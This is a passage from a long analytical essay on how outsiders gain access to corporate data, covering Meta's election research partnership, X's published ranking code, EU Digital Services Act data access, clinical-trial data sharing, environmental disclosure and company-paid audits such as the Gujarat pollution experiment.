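The academics had considerable formal protection from interference by Meta. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that they chose the research questions and that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics. But Meta's staff changed the feeds and handled the raw user data, so the academics depended on them to understand how the platform worked.

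The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, the team replaced Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In another, it removed reshared posts. Both changes greatly altered what people saw but did not measurably reduce polarisation, and people who saw no reshared posts learned less about politics. Another paper found that users saw a lot of content from like-minded sources, but this did not make them more polarised.

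Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* why he did not want other companies to copy the arrangement. He wrote in *Science* that the academics had been independent, but that it was "independence by permission from Meta".

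Wagner also thought Meta had influenced which papers were finished first. He said its researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to complete those papers before the others, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* Meta could therefore shape the first headlines without changing any results. Later papers were less likely to get as much attention. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists one on people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram, published in May 2024, and another on the spread of misinformation, published that December.

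In 2024 other researchers raised a more serious problem. During the experiment, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed to limit harmful content around the election. The paper on the chronological feed used the ordinary feed as its baseline but had not reported these changes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 posts in the ordinary feed are normally untrustworthy, compared with 8 in the chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed then reduces a user's exposure to untrustworthy posts. If emergency changes cut the ordinary feed's share to 5 but do not affect the chronological feed, the same switch appears to increase exposure. The actual experiment found that the chronological feed increased exposure to untrustworthy content. That result holds for the feed Meta ran that autumn but may not hold in a quieter year.

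Courthouse News reported that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner agreed that the company had announced them publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them widely. The study's research team replied in an online letter that acknowledged at least part of the criticism. Even when nobody hides anything, academics who can choose any question may still fail to ask about a change that only the company's engineers fully understand.

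### Closing the older tools

While these projects were under way, many more researchers relied on simpler tools. Twitter gave academics free access to its API, which let their programs request posts in bulk. Facebook's CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers track how public posts spread. Users of these tools could choose their own questions and did not have to join a partnership.

Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Twitter, by then renamed X, still sold data, including a tier priced at $5,000 a month. Since customers could buy much the same data, privacy cannot have been the main reason for refusing it to academics.

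Both companies were free to do this because they had opened the data voluntarily. A platform has little commercial reason to keep paying for a tool that mainly helps its critics, especially once public anger has shifted to other issues. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, but researchers had to apply for access and accept tighter controls.

### The ranking code of Twitter and X

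A few weeks after ending free academic access, Twitter published much of the code that chose and ranked posts for users. Anyone could read the code, so the company gave up control over who reviewed it and what they could say.

The code showed broadly how the system scored posts. The system estimated the chance that a user would like a post, reply to it, report it and so on, then multiplied each chance by a weight and added up the results. According to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, one file gave a weight of about 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about minus 369 to a report.

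For example, a 2 per cent chance of such a reply adds 1.5 points to a post's score, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report removes about 0.4, leaving 1.1. If the chance of a report rises to 0.5 per cent, the post loses more than 1.8 points and its score becomes negative. Outsiders could therefore see that the system lowered the scores of posts likely to draw reports. But the 2 per cent comes from a trained model, and they had neither that model nor the data behind it. They could not calculate a real post's score, let alone find out whether the system favoured one party.

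*What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis by New York University's research centre CSMaP, notes that Twitter had removed or simplified key parameters and model weights in the code it released. People who read the code did find evidence that it boosted verified users, and Twitter had begun to sell verification. Musk had already announced the boost, but the researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that American regulators might treat it as paid promotion and require Twitter to label the posts.

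X published new code in January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Regular updates would help with the match test, but outsiders still could not confirm that X was running the code it had published. Researchers told Engadget that they did not think the release was much use for understanding how X worked (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

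By the release of 15 May 2026, a single trained model had replaced hundreds of hand-designed features. This made the code shorter and easier to follow, but moved most of the important decisions out of the code and into what the model had learned. TikTok's code reviewers faced the same difficulty.

In February 2026 a German court ordered X to give researchers data on posts about Hungary's election. According to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, Musk replied, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." The researchers wanted to know how many people had seen and responded to particular posts, information the code does not contain.

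### A legal right to data in the European Union

The court relied on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU and covers research into "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or children. One part, in force since 2023, deals with public data, and the platforms decide on requests. Another part deals with internal data, such as what users saw in their feeds, and national regulators decide on those requests. The regulators began accepting them in late October 2025.

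At first the platforms rejected most requests for public data. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34 per cent of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33 to 61 per cent. X accepted only 4.7 per cent, according to the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms.

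In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to data. It objected to X's narrow view of who was eligible, its slow reviews, its limits on data, and its contractual ban on scraping (collecting posts automatically from the website). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these faults within six months, although the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit the changes (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

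Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) share that worry in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. An auditor could confirm that X has an application form and charges no fee without checking whether the data is complete. They also note that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of risk audits under the law.

Researchers can also sue platforms for data. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, first sued X for data about a German election and lost because it had waited too long to claim urgency. It moved faster before the Hungarian election of April 2026 and won on appeal on 17 February. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for the two organisations behind the case, explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the court recognised an individual right to data and let researchers sue where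 they are based. Other German courts need not follow the ruling, and it is unclear whether X delivered the data before Hungarians voted.

### How much of the feed researchers receive

Researchers whose access is approved may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested this with two artificial accounts, one on Instagram during the 2024 American election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election. Their software recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, and they then looked for those posts in the official research tools. The recorded posts gave them a benchmark that the companies had not supplied, which users of Facebook's flawed dataset had lacked.

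In one study, researchers could retrieve about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts they sought. Much of the loss on Instagram occurred because, for most of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since relaxed this rule twice.

| Followers an account needs | Introduced | Recorded Instagram posts left out |
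|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2% |

The 50 per cent figure is therefore out of date for Instagram, and the improvement suggests that criticism and legal pressure had some effect. But Meta made each change at its own discretion and could presumably raise the threshold again.

Deleted posts are a harder problem. By early March 2025, 23 per cent of the recorded TikTok posts were no longer available, including some with more than a million plays. Only 54 per cent of the political posts were still online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. Users have good reasons to want deleted posts to disappear, and both companies require researchers to erase their copies too. But the posts that a platform removes for breaking its rules are often the ones misinformation researchers most need.

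The tools also omit most of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 items to the user's browser but only 100 to researchers. Many of the missing items are probably technical clutter, but some seem to record whether Meta had flagged a post or limited its spread. Bekavac and Mayer used only two accounts, both steered towards politics, so they cannot say how much is missing from either platform as a whole. They do show that a researcher with full approval can miss much of what users see.

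The platforms also keep some control over researchers' work. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, a limit researchers could reach by collecting the comments on a few viral posts. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) notes that researchers outside universities must analyse data in an environment where TikTok can monitor everything they do, and that TikTok employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them.

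### Requests for internal data

Researchers could use internal data to answer questions that public posts cannot, such as whether a platform's safety measures work. Once a regulator approves a request for this data, the platform can propose changes but cannot simply refuse. The platform therefore lacks the veto that Facebook's lawyers had over Social Science One's data.

So far, regulators have been the main obstacle to access. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the EU's application website opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The regulator found, among other things, that the team had not sufficiently proved its members' status as researchers or their independence from commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure,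 so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had received no data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September the data specialist Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any requests (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

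Some of the difficulty comes from the rules, which require applicants to show that they already have funding, while funders often want to know that the data will be available. Applicants must also describe precisely the data they want, although few platforms have published useful catalogues of what they hold. Klinger and colleagues still urge researchers to keep applying, because regulators need strong requests to defend if platforms challenge them in court.

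Researchers anywhere in the world may apply, but only to study risks within the EU. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta had just agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps in the United States, subject to court approval, and the British government expected similar protections for British teenagers. Boutopoulou, who led the writing of the taskforce's report, asked who outside Meta could establish whether the protections worked.

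## Drug companies' clinical-trial data

By September 2026, social media researchers had still not received the internal data that European law promised them. Medical researchers, by contrast, have been able to request comparable data from drug companies since 2013, including individual patient records from thousands of trials, with identifying details removed. They have published hundreds of studies using these records, but very few tried to check whether a company had reported its own trial correctly.

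### Pressure from campaigners and regulators

For decades, drug companies could largely choose which of their trial results doctors saw. Ross (2024), in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*, cites research showing that about half of all trials were never published. Of those that were, 62 per cent had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the measure meant to determine whether a trial succeeded.

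In January 2013 a group that included the physician Ben Goldacre and the medical journal *BMJ* launched AllTrials, a campaign for companies to register every trial and report its methods and results. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, had already decided in 2010 to share the documents it received, according to Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*. In 2014 the agency adopted a policy of publishing companies' trial reports. It also planned to publish patient-level data, but by 2022 it had set no date.

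Drug makers had reasons to share trial data even though, unlike Huawei and TikTok, they faced no threat of a ban. They sell to health services that rely on published evidence, and if a regulator released the documents itself, the companies would no longer control the decision. In 2013 the American and European industry associations promised to share trial data while protecting patients' privacy and companies' incentives to invest. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) opened a request system that May, which grew into the shared platform ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). Johnson & Johnson looked for an independent organisation to help it keep the industry's promise and chose the Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA), according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2023).

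### How the two platforms work

On both platforms, a researcher submits a proposal that names the trials, the question and the planned statistical analysis. If reviewers approve it, the researcher signs an agreement that protects patients' privacy. The researcher then usually analyses the records in a secure workspace, a remote computer that does not let anyone download them.

On CSDR, the company sees the proposal before the reviewers do. The *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) lets some companies veto a proposal in exceptional cases, over a conflict of interest or a competitive risk, but CSDR publishes each veto and the company's reasons. A panel of four, with expertise in areas such as statistics and ethics, then decides whether to approve the proposal, and companies cannot overturn its decision. CSDR's page of usage figures, *Metrics*, lists two of 757 proposals as stopped by such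 a veto.

Companies have far more influence over which trials they offer. By September 2022 researchers had asked CSDR's members about 1,791 trials that were not on its list, and the companies had turned down 1,034. GSK refused 86 of 303, while the Japanese company Eisai refused 61 of 67. The companies probably had good reasons for some refusals, but the panel cannot rule on a trial that a company never makes available.

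At YODA, Yale makes the final decision on data requests. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) explain in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* that neither Yale's reviewers nor the company learns who is asking. The company checks whether it has the data and can anonymise the records, and YODA publishes that assessment. But Johnson & Johnson could not or would not supply 83 of the 207 unlisted trials that researchers had asked about by August 2018, mostly because they were unfinished, had only just ended or fell outside the programme.

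Johnson & Johnson also pays for YODA, so the project's independence depends on Yale's contractual authority and the public record of its decisions. Researchers may not use the data in lawsuits, and they must tell the company about notable safety findings. But YODA requires them to make their results public, whereas non-disclosure agreements kept the findings of some source-code reviews secret.

### How many researchers used the data

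Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at Duke University published an early count of requests for trial data in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, covering CSDR, YODA and a smaller platform up to the end of 2015. *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (Proffitt, 2016) reports their figures. Researchers had requested data from 505 of the 3,255 available trials, or 15.5 per cent. They had submitted 234 proposals, of which 113 had led to signed agreements. Reviewers had rejected only 12.

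Use has grown since then, including on Vivli, a newer platform that many companies share.

| Platform and date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR, April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA, April 2024 | 459 | 385 | 368 | 119 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

The figures come from *Metrics*, Ross and Vivli. By January 2026, YODA's total had risen to 215 publications, produced by 166 projects, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. All three platforms have been used much more than Kaspersky's code centres.

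The number of completed projects is a better guide to how much work researchers have done than the share of trials requested. By April 2024 researchers had requested 89.5 per cent of the trials on YODA's list, compared with 15.5 per cent in Navar's count. But YODA adds trials to its list partly because somebody has asked for them, and one request can cover many trials. One team initially asked for all 123 that YODA then listed.

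### Checking a result or asking a new question

Suppose a company reports that its drug lowers blood pressure. Researchers check that claim when they use the trial's records to recalculate the drug's effect according to the original plan. If they instead use the records to study how blood pressure changes with age, they are reusing the data for a new purpose, which isn't scrutiny of the company. Meta-analyses, which combine several trials, fall between the two because they may involve recalculating each trial's result.

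Few researchers have asked for trial data to check the original results. Navar's team found that only five of the 113 projects with agreements were re-analysing a trial's primary outcome. In *Data Sharing* (2016), Strom, Buyse and colleagues, who had served on CSDR's first review panel, counted three such requests among 177 and concluded that companies' fears about releasing the data "have not been realized".

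*Social media attention and citations of published outputs* (Anthony, Pellen and colleagues, 2021) found 89 articles published up to the end of 2019 that used data from CSDR or YODA, and none that used data from Vivli. Only three of the 89 were re-analyses. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 requests had listed validating earlier research among their aims, but only one of the three re-analyses used YODA data.

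Two of the three reanalyses disagreed with the original. One contradicted the published account of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, and the other suggested that the TORCH trial had overestimated its treatment's effect. The third confirmed the results of the SMART-AF trial. This is weak evidence about trials in general, because researchers are more likely to check a trial they already distrust.

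Siebert and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing 62 of the main trials behind drugs that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019. They obtained patient data for only ten, after a median wait of 253 days. Their re-analyses supported the original conclusions in all ten, although one published article had presented a failed result too favourably. Companies with data-sharing policies owned 40 of the 52 trials for which they obtained no data. The most common reason for refusal was that a study was still running, but some companies said the project lacked scientific merit, even though a journal had already reviewed and accepted the project's plan.

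Ten successes are encouraging but leave a lot of doubt. If a quarter of all trials would fail a re-analysis, ten chosen at random would still all pass about 6 per cent of the time. These ten were also not a random sample, and companies may share their soundest trials most readily. In a parallel project, the team drew 62 trials from those already listed on the main platforms and had secured agreement for 90 per cent of them. Getting a trial listed therefore seems harder than getting access to it afterwards.

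### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. Britain alone spent £424 million. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had supported that belief. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion depended on a Roche-funded article combining ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full.

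Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the underlying evidence. Roche offered it under a confidentiality agreement whose existence they would also have had to keep secret, and the reviewers declined. They then asked for the full study reports that companies prepare for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's plan, detailed results and descriptions of harms. Roche sent excerpts, and the European Medicines Agency released parts of the reports under its 2010 policy. The *BMJ* campaigned for the full reports until Roche agreed in 2013 to hand them over.

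In April 2014 the reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications, but did find that it caused nausea and vomiting.

Roche disagreed. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, with funding from Roche, published an analysis of patient-level data in *The Lancet* that found fewer chest complications and hospital admissions in patients given Tamiflu. They focused on patients with confirmed influenza, which is better for learning what the drug does to influenza. Cochrane's main results covered everyone treated, which is closer to what happens when doctors prescribe the drug without a test. The World Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower category of its essential medicines list in 2017, but British and American health agencies continued to recommend it for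 some patients.

To settle whether trials were missing from the published record, the reviewers needed a complete list of trials and the reports on each, not just a data portal. They got the list and the reports through four years of public pressure.

### Study 329

Study 329 compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. The company that became GSK paid for the trial, and the 2001 article about it described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective". New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over its reporting of such trials, and the settlement led the company to post study reports online.

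Le Noury and colleagues began their reanalysis, *Restoring Study 329* (2015), with that public report. They also persuaded GSK to give them access to the patient-level data and about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. The forms mattered because the original researchers had classed some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", and a table of side effects alone would not have shown how serious those events were. But the team had to read the forms through GSK's remote workspace, which was so slow that they covered only about a third of the patients.

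"Restoring Study 329" reported that depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, compared with five in the original article. The original article had described paroxetine as effective and well tolerated, but the reanalysis found that it was ineffective and had serious harms.

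The reanalysis had little practical effect, mainly because it came so late. British and American regulators had warned about antidepressants in young people in 2003 and 2004, and in 2012 GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement that partly concerned its promotion of paroxetine for children. The journal did not retract the original article when the reanalysis appeared. Anthony and colleagues found one policy document that cited the reanalysis, which it used to argue for open data.

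This was probably also the only published check that Navar's team found, because Navar said the check they found had contradicted the original trial, and the other two re-analyses came out in 2017 and 2018.

### Why so few researchers check

The platforms charge nothing, but an analysis can take months of skilled work. YODA's first project shows how much funding matters. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic gave YODA all its trial data on a controversial bone-growth product, and YODA commissioned two independent analyses. Both teams finished in 2013, and one found that the product had no proven clinical advantage over an ordinary bone graft. YODA then offered the same data to anyone who applied. It received four requests, two of which led to publications. Medtronic withdrew the data in 2015 after more than a year without a new request.

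Limited skills and awkward software also hold researchers back. By August 2018 researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 YODA projects with data access because they lacked time or the statistical expertise to use the workspace. Users reported that programs sometimes closed and lost their work. YODA has since changed its platform and begun checking each year whether projects are active, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025).

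Slow approval also deters researchers. Four CSDR proposals from 2021 took an average of 5.5 months from submission to data access. YODA aims to decide within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of receiving a signed agreement. But cost, difficulty and delay also affect researchers with new questions, so they explain the low use of the data better than they explain the shortage of checks on the original results.

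Career rewards explain that shortage better. "Scientists aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work," Navar told Proffitt. A researcher who expects a trial to hold up faces months of work for a result that journals may not want. Finding a serious error can bring much greater rewards, and two of the three re-analyses were among the 20 reuses that attracted the most public attention. This encourages researchers to check notorious trials rather than ordinary ones. Companies may resist too. Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97 per cent of trial researchers would share data for a meta-analysis but only 73 per cent for a re-analysis.

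Access could still deter misreporting even if few people use it, but the evidence for this is thin. Ross reports that Johnson & Johnson now runs all its trials intending to share the data, which gives its staff a reason to keep records that would survive a check. The ten trials that Siebert and colleagues reproduced are consistent with deterrence, but they are equally consistent with companies withholding their weaker trials. American law has also required companies to register trials and post results since 2007, and Ross cites research that found less selective reporting afterwards. Any improvement may be due more to that law than to the platforms.

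The chance of an outside check also seems too low to worry most companies. Around the end of 2019, the three platforms listed more than 7,000 trials, and the three published re-analyses amount to about one for every 2,500 trials. A check is much more likely if a drug is already controversial, so access probably does more to deter misreporting of those drugs' trials. It can't have deterred misreporting in trials like Study 329, which the company finished and published long before it expected outsiders to see the data.

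## Voluntary environmental reports and company-paid audits

Readers of a company's environmental report usually can't recalculate its figures, as researchers can with a drug trial's result once they have the trial's records. The company publishes yearly totals, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, but not the fuel bills and meter readings used to calculate them.

Nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan, France and Britain issue environmental reports. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) attributes this to growing pressure from investors, consumers, governments and campaigners. A company that publishes nothing risks its reputation and perhaps some investors, a milder threat than the bans Huawei and TikTok faced.

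Outsiders can test a published total if they have a second figure for the same company. *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP* (Stanny, 2018) compares the greenhouse gas emissions that large American electric utilities volunteered to CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data, with the emissions that the law required them to disclose. The voluntary figures should have been larger, but for some utilities they were smaller. Companies had used different accounting methods and counted different parts of their business, so a low figure was not necessarily dishonest. But a reader who saw only the voluntary figure would not have known that anything was wrong.

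*Emissions Dissonance*, a 2025 paper from King's College London, compared companies' reported emissions with satellite data and found inaccuracies. It concludes that company reporting may be necessary but is unlikely ever to be a sufficient basis for policy.

### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can also mislead readers with accurate figures through selective disclosure, which means publishing the favourable or harmless figures and omitting the damaging ones.

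Marquis, Toffel and Zhou looked for this practice in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study of 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, covering 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that listed the pollutants and resources that mattered in each company's industries and estimated how much environmental damage each one caused.

In an earlier version of the paper, Marquis and Toffel illustrate the measure with a railway company that publishes 22 of 27 relevant indicators, or 81 per cent. Those 22 account for only 51 per cent of the environmental damage the company causes. The other 49 per cent comes from the five it left out, which might include ammonia and methane. The company's score for selective disclosure is the difference between the two shares, 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30. Scores can approach 1 for a company that publishes many trivial figures and hides the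 important ones, and minus 1 for a company that does the opposite.

A reader of the railway's report sees 22 figures and no sign that others are missing. The argument that buyers can identify a bad company by what it doesn't disclose depends on their knowing what is missing, and here they would need something like Trucost's list to know.

The study found that the most environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively than others. In the earlier version, a company whose environmental damage was one standard deviation greater (a measure of the usual spread between companies) scored about 0.1 lower for selective disclosure, nearly half the usual spread in scores. Marquis and his co-authors attribute this to heavy polluters' greater risk of getting caught, since regulators, campaigners and journalists already watch them.

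The comparison between countries supports this explanation only for the more damaging companies. Those companies disclosed less selectively in countries with more environmental organisations per million people, and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Neither factor made a measurable difference to companies in general. Outside attention therefore seems to have worked where campaigners had a particular reason to look, and a cleaner company could probably publish only flattering information without anyone objecting.

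The study used Trucost's estimates of damage, which were based on each company's revenue in each industry, so two steelmakers with the same sales would look about equally damaging even if one ran much cleaner plants. The result is therefore better evidence about companies in dirty industries than about companies that operate carelessly. The score can also make a company look more open than it is. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score because those gases cause most of its damage. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, although leaving out the companies that published nothing hardly changed the results.

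### When the law requires the figures

Legal requirements can change what companies volunteer. The United States requires certain industrial plants to report their greenhouse gas emissions. In *The Effect of Plant-level Mandatory Climate Disclosure on Firm-level Voluntary Environmental Disclosure*, Wang measured how this rule affected the plants' parent companies. Wang used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the affected companies' behaviour after the rule and subtracts the change in similar companies over the same period. This removes trends that affected both groups, such as growing public concern about the climate.

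The affected companies became 9.4 to 20.8 per cent more likely to volunteer environmental data for the whole firm. One plausible reason is that a company gains less from hiding its total once part of it is public. Another is that it has already paid for some of the measuring. The estimate does not measure how accurate the disclosed figures were.

A law does not guarantee disclosure either. France required companies with more than 500 employees to report their carbon emissions, but *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only half of them filed even one report between 2014 and 2021. Virtually all of those that filed included emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, but only a fraction included the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which for many businesses are the largest part of the total.

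How well a disclosure rule works seems to depend on its design. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2024) examines rules that require companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. Shares became easier to trade after such rules took effect, which suggests that investors felt better informed. The effect was strongest where government bodies imposed the rule and companies could not avoid it by explaining why they had not complied.

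Voluntary reports can make these laws easier to introduce. CDP began by asking companies for emissions figures that many had never worked out. One company told CDP's founder, Paul Dickinson, that it had no emissions, then added that its trucks and aeroplanes produced some. According to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, more than 40 jurisdictions, from California to Qatar, now require or will soon require some form of the emissions disclosure that CDP promoted. CDP did not necessarily cause those laws, since concern about the climate was growing anyway. But thousands of companies already knew how to compile the figures that legislators demanded, which must have made the laws easier to pass and to obey.

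A voluntary figure also gives critics a claim they can hold the company to. Stanny found the utilities' discrepancies by checking the numbers they had given CDP, and could not have made that comparison for a utility that refused to report.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Unlike readers of a report, auditors can enter a factory and check the reported figures. In many industries, though, the company being inspected chooses and pays the auditor.

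Ali Enterprises was a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, whose main customer was the German retailer KiK. Western clothing companies had come under pressure over conditions at their suppliers, and certificates helped factories reassure them. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises under SA8000, a voluntary standard for labour rights and workplace safety run by Social Accountability International (SAI). Three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people.

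Zaheer (2012) reported in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* that an SA8000 audit covered a company's policies, procedures and documentation. RINA had left the factory visit to a subcontractor. According to *Fire kills 286*, by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, SAI noted in its own report on the fire that the auditors had missed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to parts of the site. The campaign adds that the audits did not reveal the barred windows or the lack of fire exits. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

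RINA defended the audit in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It said the factory had met the standard when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. Some conditions could have changed, since a manager can lock a door or remove an extinguisher in minutes, but it is harder to believe that the building lost its fire exits in two months. Even if RINA was right, the certificate was out of date by the time of the fire, and a buyer in Germany had no way to know that.

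Outsiders could not settle the argument because nobody would show them the audit report. Campaigners asked SAI and its accreditation body to release the auditors' findings and help identify the factory's customers. Both refused, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire*. In September 2018 eight organisations filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian office that handles breaches of international guidelines for multinational companies. They asked RINA to publish the report and called for an end to auditor-client contracts that prevent publication. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits.

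The certificate may even have done harm. An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to make the factory safer once it held a certificate. This probably overstates the certificate's effect, because a factory with barred windows had not been spending much on safety before. But a customer that might otherwise have sent its own inspector could cite the certificate instead and save the money.

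The Karachi case alone cannot show how much the auditor's dependence on the client mattered. The same visit could have failed because of haste or poor training, even if KiK or the Pakistani government had paid for it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change auditors' working terms at randomly chosen factories and keep them the same at the rest.

### The experiment in Gujarat

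Four economists did this with pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been legally required to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its air and water.

The system's written rules were sensible. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reporting, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, distrusted the results so much that its staff gave the reports little more than a cursory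 look.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system. They listed 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need an audit, and randomly placed half of the plants in each region under new rules. They then removed the plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups, which left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

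Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

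Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect such visits. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| Readings late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
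| Soot and dust: colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while 59 per cent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that put plants within the limit by a believable margin. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

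About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

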